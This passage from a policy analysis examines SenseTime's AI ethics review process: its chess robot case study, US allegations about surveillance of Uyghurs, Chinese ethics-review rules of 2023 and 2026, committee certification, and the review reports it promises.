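The 2021 report mentions some changes to existing projects, although they came from a data-security audit, not an ethics review. The auditors interviewed staff from five product lines, including smart cities, driving and identity verification, about development, testing and delivery. A special team then inspected "high-risk" exhibits in the company's showrooms, had their privacy problems fixed, and wrote a procedure for checking future exhibits. SenseTime doesn't identify the exhibits or the problems. Still, this account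 is more informative than the 10% figure because it describes a check that led to corrections.

The white paper's case study of ethical product design is less informative. It covers SenseRobot, a chess-playing home robot that SenseTime launched in August 2022, a month before publishing the white paper. The robot looks like a small astronaut, places pieces with millimetre precision, and teaches children Chinese chess "face to face". SenseTime lists more than 100 endgame puzzles, 26 levels of difficulty and an official grading test that children can take at home. The company says the robot gets children away from screens, improves their concentration and protects their eyesight.

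These benefits may be real, but none of them is a review finding. SenseTime's own design requirements, in the same white paper, suggest what reviewers should have asked. People must be able to stop a product when it fails, so reviewers should have asked what happens if a child's hand is under the robot's arm. The company must collect no more personal information than necessary, so they should also have asked whether the camera records the child and whether the pictures leave the house. SenseTime must also tell users about a product's limits and risks, but the case study mentions none. The company says that all its AI products go through ethics review, so reviewers presumably considered the robot. If they asked for a change, the case study would have been much better if it had described that change instead of listing benefits.

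SenseTime is restructuring several businesses, including home robots, cars, medicine and retail, into companies that each have their own chief executive and access to funding. The handbook doesn't explain whether the group's committee can still stop these companies' products. This matters for the robot because it is aimed at children, and SenseTime showed it at close to 300 events in 2025, including chess tournaments and science education days.

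### The allegations about surveillance of Uyghurs

The most serious public accusation against SenseTime is that its technology has helped the Chinese authorities persecute Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added SenseTime to its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed companies. On 10 December 2021 the Treasury Department tightened a ban on American investment in the company. Jander's article from that week, *China AI Firm's IPO Stalls After U.S. Criticism*, reports that the Treasury cited the use of SenseTime's technology to identify members of Muslim minorities and help imprison more than a million of them. SenseTime postponed its share offering, which it had hoped would raise at least $767 million, and listed in Hong Kong later that month.

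SenseTime called the accusations "unfounded" and the product of "a fundamental misperception of our Company", and said it regretted being caught up in geopolitical tension. It also said it had complied in all material respects with the laws of the places where it does business.

Jander writes that SenseTime's technology was the basis for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which tracks Uyghurs' movements, contacts and reading and picks out people as potential threats, some of whom the authorities then detain without trial. This part of the accusation needs better evidence, because the Treasury passage that Jander quotes only describes how the platform works and doesn't mention SenseTime.

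The trade listing can't be evidence that a review failed, because it came three months before SenseTime set up its committee and more than a year before the review mechanism of 2021. The investment ban came later, but Jander doesn't date the alleged uses of the technology, and they may also be older than the committee. The ban does show that a committee and published principles didn't satisfy the US government.

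The allegations can also be used to test what the review process would catch. In the 2021 report, published a month before the ban, SenseTime said AI should protect the basic rights of racial minorities and other vulnerable groups and avoid algorithmic discrimination. A product designed to single out an ethnic group would break that principle and should be rated E4, even if local law allows it.

A general face recognition system is harder to review. The same software can find a lost child or follow a dissident, and reviewers grade the product more than the customer. When they set the grade, they may not know who will buy the system or which list of faces the buyer will load into it. SenseTime requires customers to confirm that they obtained their data lawfully, but this does little to prevent surveillance that the law permits. The company's argument that it complies with the law has the same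 weakness, since the US complaint was about the conduct of the state that makes those laws.

The reviews of systems in operation that SenseTime required in 2022 should have covered any surveillance systems it sold before 2020 that were still running. Neither the white paper nor the handbook describes a review of such a system, or any rule for refusing a particular customer. A published rule on sales to police and security agencies would address the allegations more directly than principles do.

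### What Chinese law adds

Since 1 December 2023, SenseTime's committee has also had to follow national rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued these trial measures for ethics review in science and technology (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, 2023). A company that works on AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the company, experts in ethics and law, and both men and women.

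SenseTime's committee had six members in September 2022, according to the white paper, so unless it had already grown, it would have had to add at least one. The addition could matter because, under the measures, a review decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present. With four executives and two outsiders, the executives alone reach exactly two-thirds. In a committee of seven, SenseTime's own rule that outsiders hold a third of the seats would require three outsiders, and the four executives would then need one outsider's vote. But a meeting needs only five members, so if one of the three outsiders were absent, the executives could again decide alone.

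These voting rules help only if a product reaches the committee. SenseTime doesn't explain in its handbook how the ethics side's decisions relate to the committee votes described in the measures. The measures also allow two members chosen by the chair to review low-risk work without a full meeting, but any negative opinion or disagreement sends the case back to a full meeting.

In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments published a second set of trial measures, specifically for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation of the final text. Applicants must describe their algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users, assess the risks, and plan for emergencies. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the work, approve it with changes or refuse it,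 and must give reasons for a refusal. It checks approved work again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

For some work, a company's own approval isn't enough. The 2026 measures require a second review by outside experts for three kinds of development:

- systems that combine humans and machines and significantly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
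- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The 2023 measures already listed nearly the same three, alongside four kinds of biomedical research. For a private company such as SenseTime, the local authorities organise the second review. They appoint at least five experts to judge whether the company committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. None of the experts may sit on that committee. Two-thirds of them have to agree, and the committee then makes its final decision based on their result. After approval, the committee must usually check the work at least every six months.

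This is the strongest outside check on SenseTime's reviews, because people the company didn't choose can examine a particular decision. But the list doesn't match SenseTime's grades. A system that stops a car when the driver seems unwell could belong in the third category, since it acts by itself and a mistake could kill someone. A face recognition platform that alerts a police officer, who then decides what to do, doesn't clearly fit any of the three. SenseTime could grade that platform E3 (high risk) and it might still never go to the outside experts.

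Generative AI products may also be exempt from the second review, which is done by experts. Geopolitechs describes this review as mandatory for high-risk projects, but the translated text allows an exception where a product already has to go through registration or approval under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. A chatbot that can sway public opinion is therefore on the list but may be exempt. Generative AI brings in most of SenseTime's revenue, so the exception could cover much of its business. A regulator will still have looked at those products, though not necessarily at how SenseTime's committee reached its decision.

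Practice under the new rules is still developing. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry started trials in selected provincial-level regions in May. The tasks include refining local review rules, helping organisations set up committees and improving how they report reviews.

Most of the information about these reviews goes to the state. Under the 2023 measures, a company must register its committee's membership, charter and working rules on a national platform. It must also register each approved project on the expert-review list and, by 31 March each year, report on the committee's work in the previous year. Committees should make their review systems and procedures public, but neither set of measures requires them to publish decisions. Officials should therefore be able to see who sits on SenseTime's committee today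 and what it did last year, but customers and the people whose faces its products scan cannot.

Under the measures, the authorities can punish a company that obtains approval by deception or starts work without the approval it needs, and anyone may file a complaint. These provisions are a meaningful safeguard for most products but a poor one for surveillance, where the customer may be the same state that appoints the experts and receives the reports.

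### What the certificate covers

In January 2025 SenseTime's committee passed certification under a pilot run by the science ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation. SenseTime says it was among the first AI companies invited to take part. The 2023 measures had encouraged such certification but didn't require it.

The certificate applies to the committee's management system. SenseTime doesn't publish the criteria in its handbook, but the 2023 measures give a good idea of what an assessor would look for: a charter, procedures for review and supervision, rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and proper records. An assessor might also read a sample of past reviews to see whether staff followed the procedures. This would be useful evidence that the process exists outside the handbook. But it wouldn't show that the committee graded a face recognition product correctly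 or was right to approve it, because a committee can follow every step and still make a bad decision.

The pilot also tested the certification itself, and SenseTime says its participation provided experience for building the national scheme. Later that year, the committee's chair, Zhang Wang, became joint head of the AI governance group in China's national AI standards body. SenseTime is helping to shape the rules that outsiders would use to judge it, though companies often help to write technical standards and know things that officials don't.

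SenseTime's other certificates and awards are even less informative about its decisions. By 2022 it held several international certificates for information security and privacy management, which concern protecting data rather than whether a product should exist. A *Harvard Business Review* award in 2021 recognised its approach to AI ethics as a management case. In 2024 the ethics working group of a Chinese AI industry alliance named SenseTime an outstanding member while the company was a deputy leader of the group.

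### The promised review reports

In the handbook, SenseTime says that in 2026–2027 it aims to publish reports on its AI ethics reviews and their management, to become more transparent and to share "practical experience and challenges". It doesn't give a more specific date or commit to publishing particular figures. The reports could just describe the review process, as the handbook already does.

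To be useful, the reports would need to give the number of products at each level from E0 to E4, and the number that reviewers approved, sent back, refused or withdrew at each stage. Most of this should be easy to compile, since the company already has to report to the government on the committee's work every year and its online system keeps a ticket for each product. SenseTime could leave out product names to protect trade secrets. It should also describe a few cases in which the team had to change something because reviewers objected, and the chess robot would be a good first example.
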